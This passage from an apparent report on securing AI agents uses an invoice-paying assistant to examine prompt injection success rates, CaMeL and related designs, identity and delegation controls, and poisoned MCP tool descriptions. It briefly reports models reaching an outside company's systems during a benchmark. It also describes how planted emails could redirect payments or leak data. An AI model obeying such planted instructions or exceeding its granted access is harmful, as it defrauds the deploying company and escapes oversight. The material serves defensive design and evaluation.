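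Real attempts aren't independent, though, so the formula can be far off. In a test on Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If one company in 100 has an agent that always falls for an attack and the other 99 have agents that never do, the average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who picks one company at random and tries 100 times still has only a 1% chance of succeeding. Successes were similarly concentrated in Anthropic's tests. If each attempt had an independent 2.68% chance of success, 200 attempts should have broken Opus 5 in virtually all of the 40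 coding scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only 27. In the computer-use test, all five successful attempts against Opus 5 came from a single scenario.

The invoice assistant's owner can't tell from an average whether the assistant is one of the easy cases. The share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded is more informative, provided the test allowed as many attempts as a patient attacker would make.

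Attackers can also learn from their failures, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula assumes. In the competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts. For some models they rose faster at times, which may be because attackers had found a method that worked. But failures could also reveal an attack early. David C recommends logging failed tool calls for this reason, since an attacker will probably have to refine the attack.

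An attacker who doesn't care which company pays could send the same email to hundreds of them. Among companies that use the same model, the email will tend to have the same result, so it may fail at almost all of them or work at many at once.

### What would settle the question

The strongest evidence that a model can separate instructions from data would be a proof about a working model. Its designers would have to specify which decisions a supplier's email must never change, such as which tools the assistant may use and whose instructions it follows. They would then have to prove that no email could change those decisions and that the assistant could still process invoices. A proof that every model able to use emails is open to prompt injection, whatever its architecture, would rule separation out. The 2026 impossibility proof is narrower because it assumes that nothing enforces the separation.

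Without a proof, the best evidence would come from testing the same model with and without the separating design. An outside team would need to know how the design works, tailor its attacks to that design and make many attempts in each scenario. The team would also need to report how much ordinary work the model could still do, because a model that ignored every email would pass the security test.

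Even if every attack in a test fails, the test only puts an upper limit on the attack success rate. For *n* independent attempts, that limit is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, Fable 5.1 directly answered 2,826 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded. That would put the rate below roughly 0.1% if the attempts were independent and typical. Those assumptions are doubtful because the fallback system had already diverted about 64% of the requests to Opus 4.8. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million failed attempts with no successes, and the result would apply only to attackers as good as the ones in the test.

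## Can rules enforced outside the model contain a misled agent?

No test can show that the invoice assistant's model will never follow a planted instruction. The company can still limit what happens if it does by having ordinary software check each tool call before it runs. These checks are deterministic controls, meaning that the same request always gets the same decision, however persuasive the email behind it. David C recommends focusing on such controls rather than only trying to keep malicious text away from the model. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) likewise points companies that deploy agents to "established, deterministic, and infrastructure-level security practices".

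*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principles behind these controls. The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarise them. Besides least privilege, the principles include complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object, and fail-safe defaults, which mean refusing anything not expressly permitted. For the invoice assistant, complete mediation means checking every tool call, and fail-safe defaults mean keeping a list of approved payees instead of a list of known fraudsters.

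None of these principles requires the restricted program to behave well. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "confinement" for letting a borrowed program use data without being able to release it. A company that gives its supplier records to a model it can't fully trust has much the same problem.

### How CaMeL works

The best-known attempt to apply these principles to agents is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It divides the work between two models, as Willison proposed in 2023, and adds labels to the data. The steps below follow the description in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) and use the invoice assistant as the example.

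1. The clerk asks the assistant to go through the new supplier emails and request payment for each invoice that matches an order. A privileged model receives this request but none of the emails.
2. The privileged model writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the emails, extracts an invoice number and an amount from each, looks up the order and, if the amounts agree, requests payment to the supplier's account on file.
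3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Whenever the program needs something from an email, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return the values the program asked for.
4. The interpreter stores each value with labels that record where it came from and who may read it. The invoice number carries the label of the supplier's email.
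5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that looks at the tool, its inputs and their labels. The policy allows or refuses the call and gives a reason. A payment policy could require that the account number came from the accounting system.

Suppose an email contains a hidden instruction to pay a different account. The quarantined model may well follow it, but it can't call the payment tool, and the privileged model never receives the instruction. The attacker can only change the values the quarantined model returns. If the privileged model had written a flawed plan that took the account number from the email, the label would show the number's source at step 5 and the policy would block the payment.

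CaMeL therefore needs both the split between models, which protects the choice of actions, and the labels, which protect the data those actions use. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which the quarantined model extracts a recipient's email address from an untrusted message, and the address keeps its untrusted label all the way to the email tool. The policy accepts an untrusted address but requires a trusted subject and body. Another company might want the opposite, so the protection depends on someone choosing the right policy.

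That choice is difficult because the assistant finds the supplier's account by looking up an invoice number that came from an email. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL uses a cautious labelling rule that gives a derived value the least trusted label among its inputs. Applied strictly here, the rule would make the account number untrusted, even though it came from the company's own records. A policy that refused all untrusted inputs would then block every payment, so the developers would have to write an exception and make sure attackers couldn't use it.

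### What CaMeL's guarantee leaves out

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that the policies are correct. The survey *SoK* (2026) lists both assumptions as limitations, along with side channels and harmful combinations of data flows that the policies permit individually. If the clerk pasted a supplier's text into the request, that text would reach the privileged model, which writes the plan.

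A side channel is an indirect signal that reveals information without breaking a rule. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, discuss three: how many times a program repeats an action, whether it produces an error, and how long it takes. For example, an outside server that receives one lookup for each unpaid invoice could count the lookups and learn how many bills the company has not paid.

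Tallam and Miller also point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final output to the user. A summary could repeat a planted instruction, and a person might then carry it out. This resembles the fraud against the finance officer in OWASP's guidance.

### Simpler designs

Developers can also apply the idea behind CaMeL in simpler ways. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six patterns that share one principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what narrower agents could do safely. The table applies their patterns to the invoice assistant.

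| Pattern | How the assistant would work | What a malicious email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns the clerk's request into one of a few preset commands and never sees the results | Nothing through the model, which doesn't read the email |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything | Change the content of those calls, such as the wording of a reply |
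| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each email and returns only a yes or no, or a number | Get that one email misclassified |
| Dual model | The planning model handles text from an email as a named variable that it cannot open | Put false or harmful content into the variable |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program before reading anything, as in CaMeL | Change the content of permitted calls, unless label checks prevent it |
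| Context minimisation | The software removes the clerk's request before the model writes its answer | Mislead the model as before, since this pattern guards against malicious text in the request |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the map-reduce pattern with an agent that looks for invoices among files and sends them to an accounting department. The most an attacker can do with a malicious file is get it marked as an invoice, and the researchers note that the attacker could achieve the same thing by supplying an actual invoice. The pattern therefore limits the harm from prompt injection, but the accounting department still has to deal with fake invoices.

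David C cites an even simpler rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. A supplier can submit an invoice and perhaps ask whether the company has paid it, so an assistant that has read a supplier's email can do only those things and can't request a payment.

This would make the assistant safe in roughly the same way as the invoice portal, and for the same reason. But it would also make the assistant little more than a portal that accepts emails. The company could recover some of the assistant's usefulness by having a restricted model read the emails and enter the details in a form, and having separate software check those details against the orders.

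Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. The properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The limit applies until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. The third property is broader than its equivalent in the list of abilities that the MCP project discussed because it covers changes as well as sending data out, so the rule applies to a fraudulent payment even if no data leaves the company.

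The invoice assistant has all three properties. The company could accept emails only from known suppliers, but criminals sometimes take over a genuine supplier's mailbox. It could cut off access to the financial records, but then the assistant could not match anything. The practical choice is to have the clerk approve each payment. Meta concedes that people may confirm warnings blindly, and that some agents run in the background, where human approval would be disruptive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

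### Isolation and the software around the model

Rules about tool calls don't help if an agent can get around the software that enforces them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating the model like an untrusted user of a shared computer. The software around the model corresponds to the kernel, the core of an operating system, which decides what each program may do, and tools correspond to the requests that programs make to the kernel. By this analogy, an agent's software should stay secure when its model falls for a phishing email, just as an operating system has to when a user falls for one.

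In a comparison of four open-source agents of the OpenClaw type, none isolated one tool's data from another's, because all four put trusted and untrusted text into a shared context. An operating system would give each task its own memory. An agent could similarly give each tool call only the data it needs and pass results through fixed channels.

The agents did better on sandboxes and network filtering, but only NemoClaw, which runs an entire agent inside a sandbox, had full versions of both. IronClaw ran tools in a restricted environment when it called them directly, but not when it reached them through an MCP server. The invoice assistant reaches all its tools through MCP, so it would lose most of that protection. Pirch and colleagues found that several protections failed against attackers with modest abilities, and that operating-system techniques could fix many of the weaknesses. They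 also concluded that some agent capabilities remain "insecure by design".

Isolation also has to work against a capable model that nobody has misled. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) drew attention to an OpenAI test in which models trying to complete a cybersecurity benchmark accessed the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. Its recommendations include isolating agents and requiring human approval for high-impact actions, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026).

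ASD has also issued guidance on how agentic AI harnesses, the software around the model, affect security and operational risk. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the agency urges controls in the harness. A company buying a model today needs these controls even if a later model can separate instructions from data.

Every harness currently has its own way of adding such controls. The Agent Control Standard, which its developers donated to OWASP's generative AI project in 2026, is meant to standardize this. According to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*, it defines how agent platforms provide hooks, which are points where other software can inspect an action and intervene. Companies write their policies as declarations that work across agent frameworks. The invoice company could then write its payment rule once and keep it after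 changing frameworks, but it would still have to work out what the rule should be.

### Harmful uses of permitted actions

Rules can block forbidden actions but can't detect harmful uses of permitted ones, which is the main difficulty with all these controls. For example, the payment software can't block payment for goods that never arrived unless a record shows that they didn't. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which specific actions it may take there.

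Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a file assistant that commits in advance to two harmless commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. A planted instruction could still lead it to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. In another case, an email assistant has permission to reply to a message, and the attacker gets it to hide private information in the reply, even though the plan and the recipient are what the user wanted.

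Companies can block some harmful actions that their rules would otherwise allow by giving the software more facts to check. Accounts departments already compare invoices with the order and the delivery record before paying. The same check would stop a misled agent from paying for goods that never arrived. It would also block payment to an honest supplier who had delivered half an order and billed for half, unless a rule allowed partial deliveries. Adding such exceptions makes the rules longer, and a clerk still has to decide the cases they don't cover.

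Rules can also cover a whole sequence of actions. CaMeL's policies judge one tool call at a time, so Nikolaou and colleagues added a check on the entire plan before any of it runs. Their software converts the plan into a finite-state machine, a map of every step the program could take and what could follow it. A program called a model checker then searches that map for any path that breaks a rule. One of their rules is:

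AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

"AG" means "on every path, at every step", so the rule forbids any payment in the plan whose recipient or amount comes from tainted data, meaning data an untrusted source has influenced. Other rules can require, for example, approval before an action, or that someone eventually resolves or escalates every incident. If the model checker finds a violation, it returns the offending path and the privileged model tries to repair the plan.

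The invoice company could use this check to require the clerk's approval before every large payment. But the check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects safe plans. It also covers only one plan at a time, so stopping a fraud spread over several weeks of separate requests would require another control, such as a monthly limit. And someone still has to describe the harm precisely enough to write the rule.

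### What the rules cost in usefulness

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks vary widely. Tallam and Miller report that an agent using CaMeL completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, but give no figure for an agent without it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stopped nearly all the benchmark's attacks "while maintaining comparable task performance". *EvoSafeHarness* (Xiao, 2026) reports completing 82.8% of AgentDojo tasks with no successful attacks and calls this twice CaMeL's result, which would put CaMeL at about 41%. Differences in the models and policies may explain much of the gap, so none of these figures necessarily applies to a company's own agent.

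AgentDojo may also be too easy a test for some defences. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced more open-ended tasks to test whether defences are practical to deploy. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran several defences on those tasks, with two inexpensive models, and measured how much ordinary work the agents completed when not under attack.

| Defence | Tasks completed with GPT-4o-mini | Tasks completed with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
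|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 36.7% |
| DRIFT, which enforces rules on the agent's actions | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Progent, which enforces rules on tool calls | Below 7% | Below 7% |
| PIGuard, a filter | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| ProtectAI, a filter | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Progent had preserved usefulness on AgentDojo, so its poor result here suggests that its rules suited the older tasks better. Filters reduced usefulness at least as much. One defence, ROPE, blocked most of the fixed attacks without making the agent much less useful. When *AutoDojo* adapted its attacks, success rates against DRIFT roughly doubled, from 3.6% to 7.7% on GPT-4o-mini, while Progent and ROPE held up better. Both models tested were well behind the best available in 2026, and a stronger model might work around the restrictions more successfully.

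Much of the lost usefulness probably comes from tasks in which the agent can't know what to do until it has read something. In the email assistant case of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, one request is to reply to a message with whatever information the sender wants. The message has to influence what the agent looks up, so a rule that prevents this also prevents the task. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 41 defences and found that most could not support tasks that depend on context in this way, and that 33 of the 41 needed extra computation.

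CaMeL's extra computation comes mainly from running a second model. Tallam and Miller estimated that checking ten emails could add more than ten seconds, based on response times for GPT-4, now an old model. They reported that reusing approved plans and reading structured documents with ordinary software cut the delay by up to half in internal tests. The delay could be acceptable for an assistant that pays invoices overnight. Maintaining a policy for every tool may be a bigger burden, especially in a company with hundreds of them.

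These drawbacks may explain why adoption has been slow. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* found no version of CaMeL ready for production use and reported that no mainstream agent harness, including Claude Code and GitHub Copilot Agent, had adopted such patterns. Sophos sells security products, but its criticism applies to the whole industry.

More recent work tries to preserve more of the agent's usefulness by fitting the rules to the agent. EvoSafeHarness, which Xiao describes, searches for a combination of written policy and program code that suits a particular model and type of work. A separate adversarial review rejects rules that only help on the benchmark. On another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Agent, EvoSafeHarness cut the average attack success rate from 45.6% to 10.0% and lowered usefulness by only 3.3 percentage points. The rules that worked on AgentDojo also worked unchanged on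 AgentDyn's tasks.

This improves the trade-off but provides weaker assurance. CaMeL's design prevents an email from adding a tool call, whereas EvoSafeHarness's zero on AgentDojo is a test result. When attackers could refine their attacks up to 16 times, Xiao reports only that the average success rate stayed below 20%. EvoSafeHarness also writes its policy in ordinary language, which isn't a deterministic control if a model has to interpret it. The whole-plan check from Nikolaou and colleagues instead avoids wasted work by rejecting an unsafe plan before the agent starts carrying it out.

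### How to find out whether rules are enough

Benchmarks need to record why attacks succeed as well as how often. Some attacks succeed because the policy contains a mistake or the agent finds a way around the check, and developers can fix these problems. In other attacks, every tool call obeys every rule and the company still loses money. If most successful attacks on well-written policies were of this second kind, stricter enforcement would achieve little, and companies would have to rely on better models, closer supervision or narrower tasks.

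A fair test of rules enforced outside the model would need the same kind of informed attackers used to test the model itself, and tasks where emails legitimately change what the agent should do. Current benchmarks fall short. *AgentDyn* acknowledges that its tasks can't capture the full complexity of real settings and that its attacks are relatively weak against the latest models. Its results are therefore more informative about usefulness than about security.

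Proofs could answer part of the question. *The LLMbda Calculus* includes a theorem about noninterference, the property that changing untrusted data cannot change protected results. Tallam and Miller want a computer-checked proof of a similar property for CaMeL, that its interpreter and policy engine let secrets out only through channels the company has approved. Such a proof would rule out a large class of failures. But the invoice assistant needs an approved channel from the supplier's email to the payment request, and a proof can't show that the company should pay a particular invoice.

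The company could start by running the proposed rules on a few years of its past invoices, including the frauds it eventually discovered. It could then count how many frauds the rules would have stopped and how many honest payments they would have sent back to the clerk.

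## Do existing identity and permission systems fit agents?

The payment system must identify who is making a request and determine what that party may do before it can apply any rule to the invoice assistant. Companies already have systems for this, built for employees and ordinary programs.

A person might authenticate with a password and a phone, while a program usually proves that it holds a secret key. Role-based access control then determines what that person or program may do. An administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as "accounts clerk", and assigns the roles to people or programs. The software allows a request if at least one of the requester's roles includes the permission needed.

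OAuth, a widely used authorisation standard, lets a program act for someone with limited access. If the clerk gave the assistant a password instead, the assistant could do anything the clerk can. With OAuth, the clerk logs in to an authorisation server and agrees to a limited set of permissions, called scopes. The server then issues the assistant a token, a digital pass that covers only those scopes and usually expires after a set time. The assistant presents the token with each request, and the payment system checks it.

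### A valid token and a bad reason

Suppose the company has put an invoice on hold because half the goods never arrived. Someone emails the assistant from an unfamiliar address, claiming that the supplier has now delivered the rest and that the clerk wants the invoice paid. Both claims are false, but the assistant accepts them and requests the payment.

| Check | What it decides | Result for this payment |
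|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Whether the request comes from the assistant | It does |
| Role-based access control | Whether the assistant's role includes requesting payments | It does |
| OAuth token | Whether the token is genuine, still valid and covers payment requests | It is, and it does |

The company pays for goods it doesn't have, even though every check returns the correct result. None of the checks covers the reason for the payment, which came from a stranger's email.

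The same gap exists with people, since a clerk's login remains valid when a fraudster talks the clerk into releasing an invoice. Companies have relied on the clerk's judgement to prevent this, and on being able to hold the clerk responsible afterwards. With an agent, they rely on the model's judgement instead. People disagree about whether identity systems should now help prevent such misuse.

### The case for extending current standards

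NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, presents many current identity problems with agents as old mistakes. People share their own passwords with agents. Developers leave long-lived keys in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds a key can use it. Companies grant agents much broader access than their tasks need. Security teams have known the remedies for years, so on this view the urgent job is to apply them.

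The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) supports this with examples. The Foundation maintains identity standards, and members of its community group on AI identity wrote the filing. They call credential sharing the most pressing threat, because an agent's actions look the same in logs as those of the person whose login it uses. Members described private equity firms whose assistants used partners' credentials to read files and email during merger negotiations, and insurers whose agents decided claims while logged in as human adjusters. Some companies stored tokens with four-month lifetimes for their agents. These examples show that the practices exist in regulated industries, but the filing gives no counts to show how common they are.

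The group wants each agent to have its own identity, linked to the person or organisation it acts for. Most tokens should expire within minutes and carry fewer permissions each time one agent hands work to another. Tool providers should publish signed descriptions of their tools, so that an agent can check which provider it is dealing with. OpenID Federation, the Foundation's own standard, is one way to distribute that trust, though the group acknowledges that it does not address prompt injection. In the case of the held invoice, these measures would not stop the payment, but they would help investigators by producing a log showing that the assistant, not the clerk, requested it.

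NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products, has proposed something closer to the problem. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from February, outline a project to apply existing standards to agents inside companies. Besides OAuth, they list:

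- OpenID Connect, which adds authentication to OAuth
- SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities
- SCIM, which creates, updates and removes accounts across systems
- Next Generation Access Control, which bases decisions on attributes of users and data

They also propose tracking where an agent's prompts and input data came from, so that a policy can take the source into account. The payment system could then detect that the request depended on an email and have the clerk confirm it. This resembles CaMeL's labels and would probably have the same difficulty, since almost everything the assistant does depends on some email.

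In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues put the hardest questions to the public: how a company can apply least privilege when it can't fully predict what an agent will need to do, how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and who may see an answer that combines data from several sources. The last question is the central issue in Anthropic's salary example. Their project also excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, so it wouldn't cover another company's agent that contacted the invoice assistant.

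The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo's (2026) description of a conference session on 10 November. Galluzzo still calls the project "planned". Meanwhile, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens in September and continued its series on agent identity in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

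#### What MCP and newer extensions add

MCP already builds on these standards. Booth and colleagues describe OAuth, based on the draft of version 2.1, as its primary method for authorising agents' access. A company can therefore use familiar technology to control the assistant's connections to its email, accounting and payment servers. But authorisation in MCP is optional, and a token that lets the assistant call the payment server doesn't show that a particular payment is justified.

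Finer permissions could close part of that gap. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that replaces broad scopes with detailed ones. The clerk could authorise payment of five named invoices up to stated amounts, and the payment system would refuse the held invoice because it wasn't among them. But the clerk would first have to work out which invoices to pay, which is much of the work the company bought the assistant to do.

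Standards writers have not settled on one design. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, Flanagan (2026) surveyed the proposals in December after a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards. Two independent proposals are both called AAuth. One, by Dick Hardt, is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while the other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth. A working group of the task force is developing a third proposal, the AI Identity Management System, and Flanagan mentions many other drafts. A company that adopts one of these proposals now may have to replace it later, which is a practical reason to start with established parts, such as separate identities and short-lived tokens.

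### The case that identity is the wrong basis

*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) argues that traditional access control suits agents badly because it is "fundamentally identity-centric". Such a system authenticates a party, gives it fixed permissions and allows whatever falls within them. The system has little information about how sensitive the data is, why the agent wants it, what the agent did earlier or where the data will go next. An agent can therefore misuse its legitimate access even when nobody has attacked it.

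Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it describes, the type of information and the conditions under which it is shared. For example, an agent may properly send medical details to a health application but not to a restaurant-booking service, yet a permission to "send customer data" would allow both.

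Their proposed design puts a small program called a sidecar next to each agent, and every outgoing request has to pass through it:

1. A central system, which the agent can't alter, sends security policies to the sidecar.
2. The sidecar intercepts each tool call, message or data transfer before it happens.
3. A classifier sends clear-cut cases to fixed rules, including ordinary role-based access control.
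4. Cases that depend on context go to a separate engine, which considers the user's intent, the current task, the sensitivity of the data and the agent's recent actions.
5. The sidecar allows, changes or blocks the request, or asks a person to decide.

The fixed rules would not flag the held invoice. The context engine might detect that the clerk never released the hold, provided it had access to that record and relied on it rather than on the email.

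Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate the context the agent supplies to the engine. They criticise earlier defences for letting a language model judge context, but their own design's policies include a list of "approved models for semantic evaluation", so some decisions would still depend on a model, although a separate one from the agent. They offer the design as a starting point for research and report no tests of it.

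They also keep role-based access control and want the central system that sets policies to connect to a company's existing identity systems. So in practice, both sides would give the assistant its own account and limited permissions. Tran and colleagues would add a judgement about each sensitive action, and the concept paper's proposal to track the sources of data could supply some of the information for that judgement. Readers of NIST's August post disagree more sharply. One commented that companies can't simply extend identity management to agents, because permissions limit what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

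### How one agent passes authority to another

Delegation makes the gap harder to close because the agent that acts may be several steps from the person who wanted something done. Suppose the invoice assistant sends a disputed bill to the company's contracts agent, which has to read the supplier's contract. In a well-designed system, it would work like this:

1. The clerk authorises the assistant to handle supplier invoices. The authorisation server issues a token that names the assistant as the party acting and the clerk as the person it acts for.
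2. The assistant asks the server to exchange its token for one that the contracts agent can use. The new token names the contracts agent as the party acting. It still names the clerk, and it records that the work came through the assistant.
3. The server narrows the permissions. The assistant could read invoices and request payments, but the new token only allows reading this supplier's contract.
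4. The contracts agent presents the token to the document store. The store checks who is acting, for whom and within which limits, and it logs the whole chain.
5. If the clerk cancels the task, the server stops issuing and renewing tokens for it.

Current systems often fall short of this. The OpenID Foundation group describes a request that goes from a person to a personal agent, then to a specialised agent, then to an outside service's agent. The last system may receive only the name of the last agent, because existing token formats don't cleanly represent where such a request came from. A service that doesn't receive the whole chain is easy to turn into a confused deputy. NIST names Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one attempt to carry the details of an authorisation along the chain and narrow it at each step.

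Narrowing has a cost as well. The strictest rule would let the contracts agent do only what the clerk, the assistant and the contracts agent may all do:

allowed = clerk's permissions ∩ assistant's permissions ∩ contracts agent's permissions

Under this rule, no one could gain access by going through another agent. But the clerk may have no right to read contracts, and that may be why the company has a contracts agent. In that case, the rule would stop the contracts agent from doing its job. If the company let the agent use its own broader access, a misled assistant could ask it for information the clerk isn't allowed to see. As a compromise, the company could let the contracts agent read the contract but return only the answer to a set question, such as whether the contract allows part-payment. Someone would have to define those questions in advance.

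Withdrawing permission is also harder along a chain of agents. Many systems check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it, so a token can keep working after the clerk cancels the task. The delays can add up when agents exchange tokens at other servers, perhaps run by other companies, that haven't received the cancellation. If every new token lasts five minutes and each agent exchanges its token just before it expires, the last of three tokens could work for up to 15 minutes after the cancellation. Servers can bring the limit back to five minutes by never letting a new token outlast the one it came from. The four-month tokens that members of the OpenID group found might keep working for months after the clerk cancels the task.

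Checking with the server before every request would make withdrawal almost immediate, but it would add traffic, and the system would stop working whenever the server did. Neither method can recall a payment that has already gone out or a contract that another agent has already read.

### Human approval and second opinions

An agent can ask its user to approve an action when permissions can't determine whether it is justified, but NIST warns that too many requests lead to consent fatigue. Attackers already exploit this by sending so many login notifications to a victim's phone that the victim eventually approves one. Even without an attacker, an agent that keeps asking for access can train its user to click "allow" automatically, so the company records human approval for actions that no human considered.

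The post gives no measurements of how quickly approvers stop paying attention, but this surely depends on how the request is designed. A request to release invoice 4417, which the clerk put on hold on Tuesday, gives the clerk something to check, unlike a request for access to the payment tool. NIST also mentions approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a set of actions once instead of approving each one. This means fewer requests, but the clerk has to foresee problems that may only become apparent when the assistant reads the emails.

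Another option is to have a second agent review the first one's requests. It won't get tired, but it may miss the same attacks. Suppose a planted email misleads the assistant 1% of the time. If the reviewer also fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, an attack gets past both once in 10,000 attempts. But the failures probably aren't independent. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. If a reviewer missed successful attacks at similar rates, 44 to 81 in 10,000 attempts would get through. The true figure could be much lower, because a reviewer has a different task from the agent it checks and may never see the email. A reviewer that compares the request with the company's own records, without reading the assistant's explanation, should share fewer of the assistant's mistakes.

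### How experts ranked agent permissions

Security experts consider agent permissions one of the more important unsolved problems, according to the agenda *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). It comes mainly from RAND, a US research organisation, and Irregular, an AI security company. The researchers interviewed senior experts to identify possible priorities. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then refined and scored these priorities at a workshop, and seven more experts judged how hard each would be to carry out.

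Permission frameworks for agents came third in average importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI assets and better sharing of information about incidents. Gekker and colleagues describe the aim as detailed, auditable permissions governed by policy. The frameworks were not among the ten most cost-effective priorities, a ranking that also reflected the effort required and how much work was already under way. The experts may have thought that permission frameworks would be hard to build, or that enough people were already working on them. Flanagan's survey makes the second explanation plausible.

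The ranking records the opinions of a small group, and several of the agenda's authors could profit from it. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and two of them co-founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing agents, and the disclosure statement lists permission frameworks among the recommendations that could expand its market. RAND gave the statement to independent reviewers and asked whether the methods could have favoured these interests.

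Gekker and colleagues write that AI security is more than an extension of traditional cybersecurity, but they want the field to adapt proven approaches where they apply and to develop new ones only for risks that require them.

### What evidence would decide between the two cases

Incident records would help most if they noted what kind of authority the agent used. Some agents will have used a borrowed login, an old key or much broader access than they needed. Current standards already have remedies for these problems, so the case for extending those standards would be strong if such problems accounted for most of the losses. Other agents will have had their own identity, a fresh token and narrow permissions, and still have paid the wrong invoice. A large share of such cases would support Tran and colleagues. The credential sharing that the OpenID group describes makes this hard to measure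 today, because logs often don't show whether a person or an agent acted.

Researchers could also test the two approaches on the same agent. They would first give it well-designed OAuth permissions, then add information about where each request's data came from, and finally add a context engine like the one Tran and colleagues propose. At each stage, attackers who knew the design would try to make the agent take harmful actions that its permissions allow. The researchers would count how many attacks succeeded, how many legitimate requests the system blocked and how often it had to ask a person. If the context engine stopped few of the attacks that had succeeded with the source information alone, companies could do without it.

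Delegation needs to be tested with products from several vendors, and the NCCoE's planned project could do this. The testers could set up a chain of four agents, cancel the original permission halfway through a task and time how long the last agent keeps working. They could also check whether the last agent's log still names the person who started the task.

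## Do software supply-chain checks cover tools chosen while the agent runs?

The invoice assistant could have its own identity and narrow permissions and still connect to an accounting server that isn't the program the company approved. Companies already have ways to avoid this problem with software they didn't write. For the outside code in the invoice portal, the security team would typically take four steps before release:

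1. List every outside component in the software bill of materials, including the components that other components need.
2. Pin each component to an exact version, usually by recording its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. If anyone changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches and the installation stops.
3. Verify the publisher's digital signature, which shows who released the file and that nobody has altered it since.
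4. Scan the components for known flaws and suspicious code.

Updates go through the same steps. All four need a file to check and a chance to check it before anyone uses it. When an agent picks up a tool while it runs, there may be no file and no chance to check the tool before the agent uses it.

### Tools that change after approval

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) explains that a local MCP server shares the host's trust boundary, whereas a remote one is a network service with the security needs of a web application. The company has a copy of a local server's code and can pin it, but the operator of a remote server can replace the code at any time. The assistant would then use the new version without the company installing anything.

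Rewording a tool's description can change which tool an agent's model picks. Ordinary software also calls outside services that change, but a programmer decided in advance what the invoice portal sends to such a service and how it uses the answer, so rewording the service's documentation wouldn't affect the portal.

Skills are even harder to check in advance. As Pirch and colleagues explain, a skill describes how to reach a goal, and the model selects which tools to call at run time, so the same skill can lead to different actions depending on the task, the model and other context. Some agents can also install skills themselves from marketplaces that offer more than a million.

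### Attacks through tool descriptions

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) credits practitioners with first drawing attention to poisoned tool descriptions, citing a notice that the security company Invariant Labs published in April 2025. In such an attack, the tool's code can be harmless, so a scanner that reads only code would find nothing wrong. In a related attack, the "rug pull", a server works as expected until people trust it and then becomes malicious.

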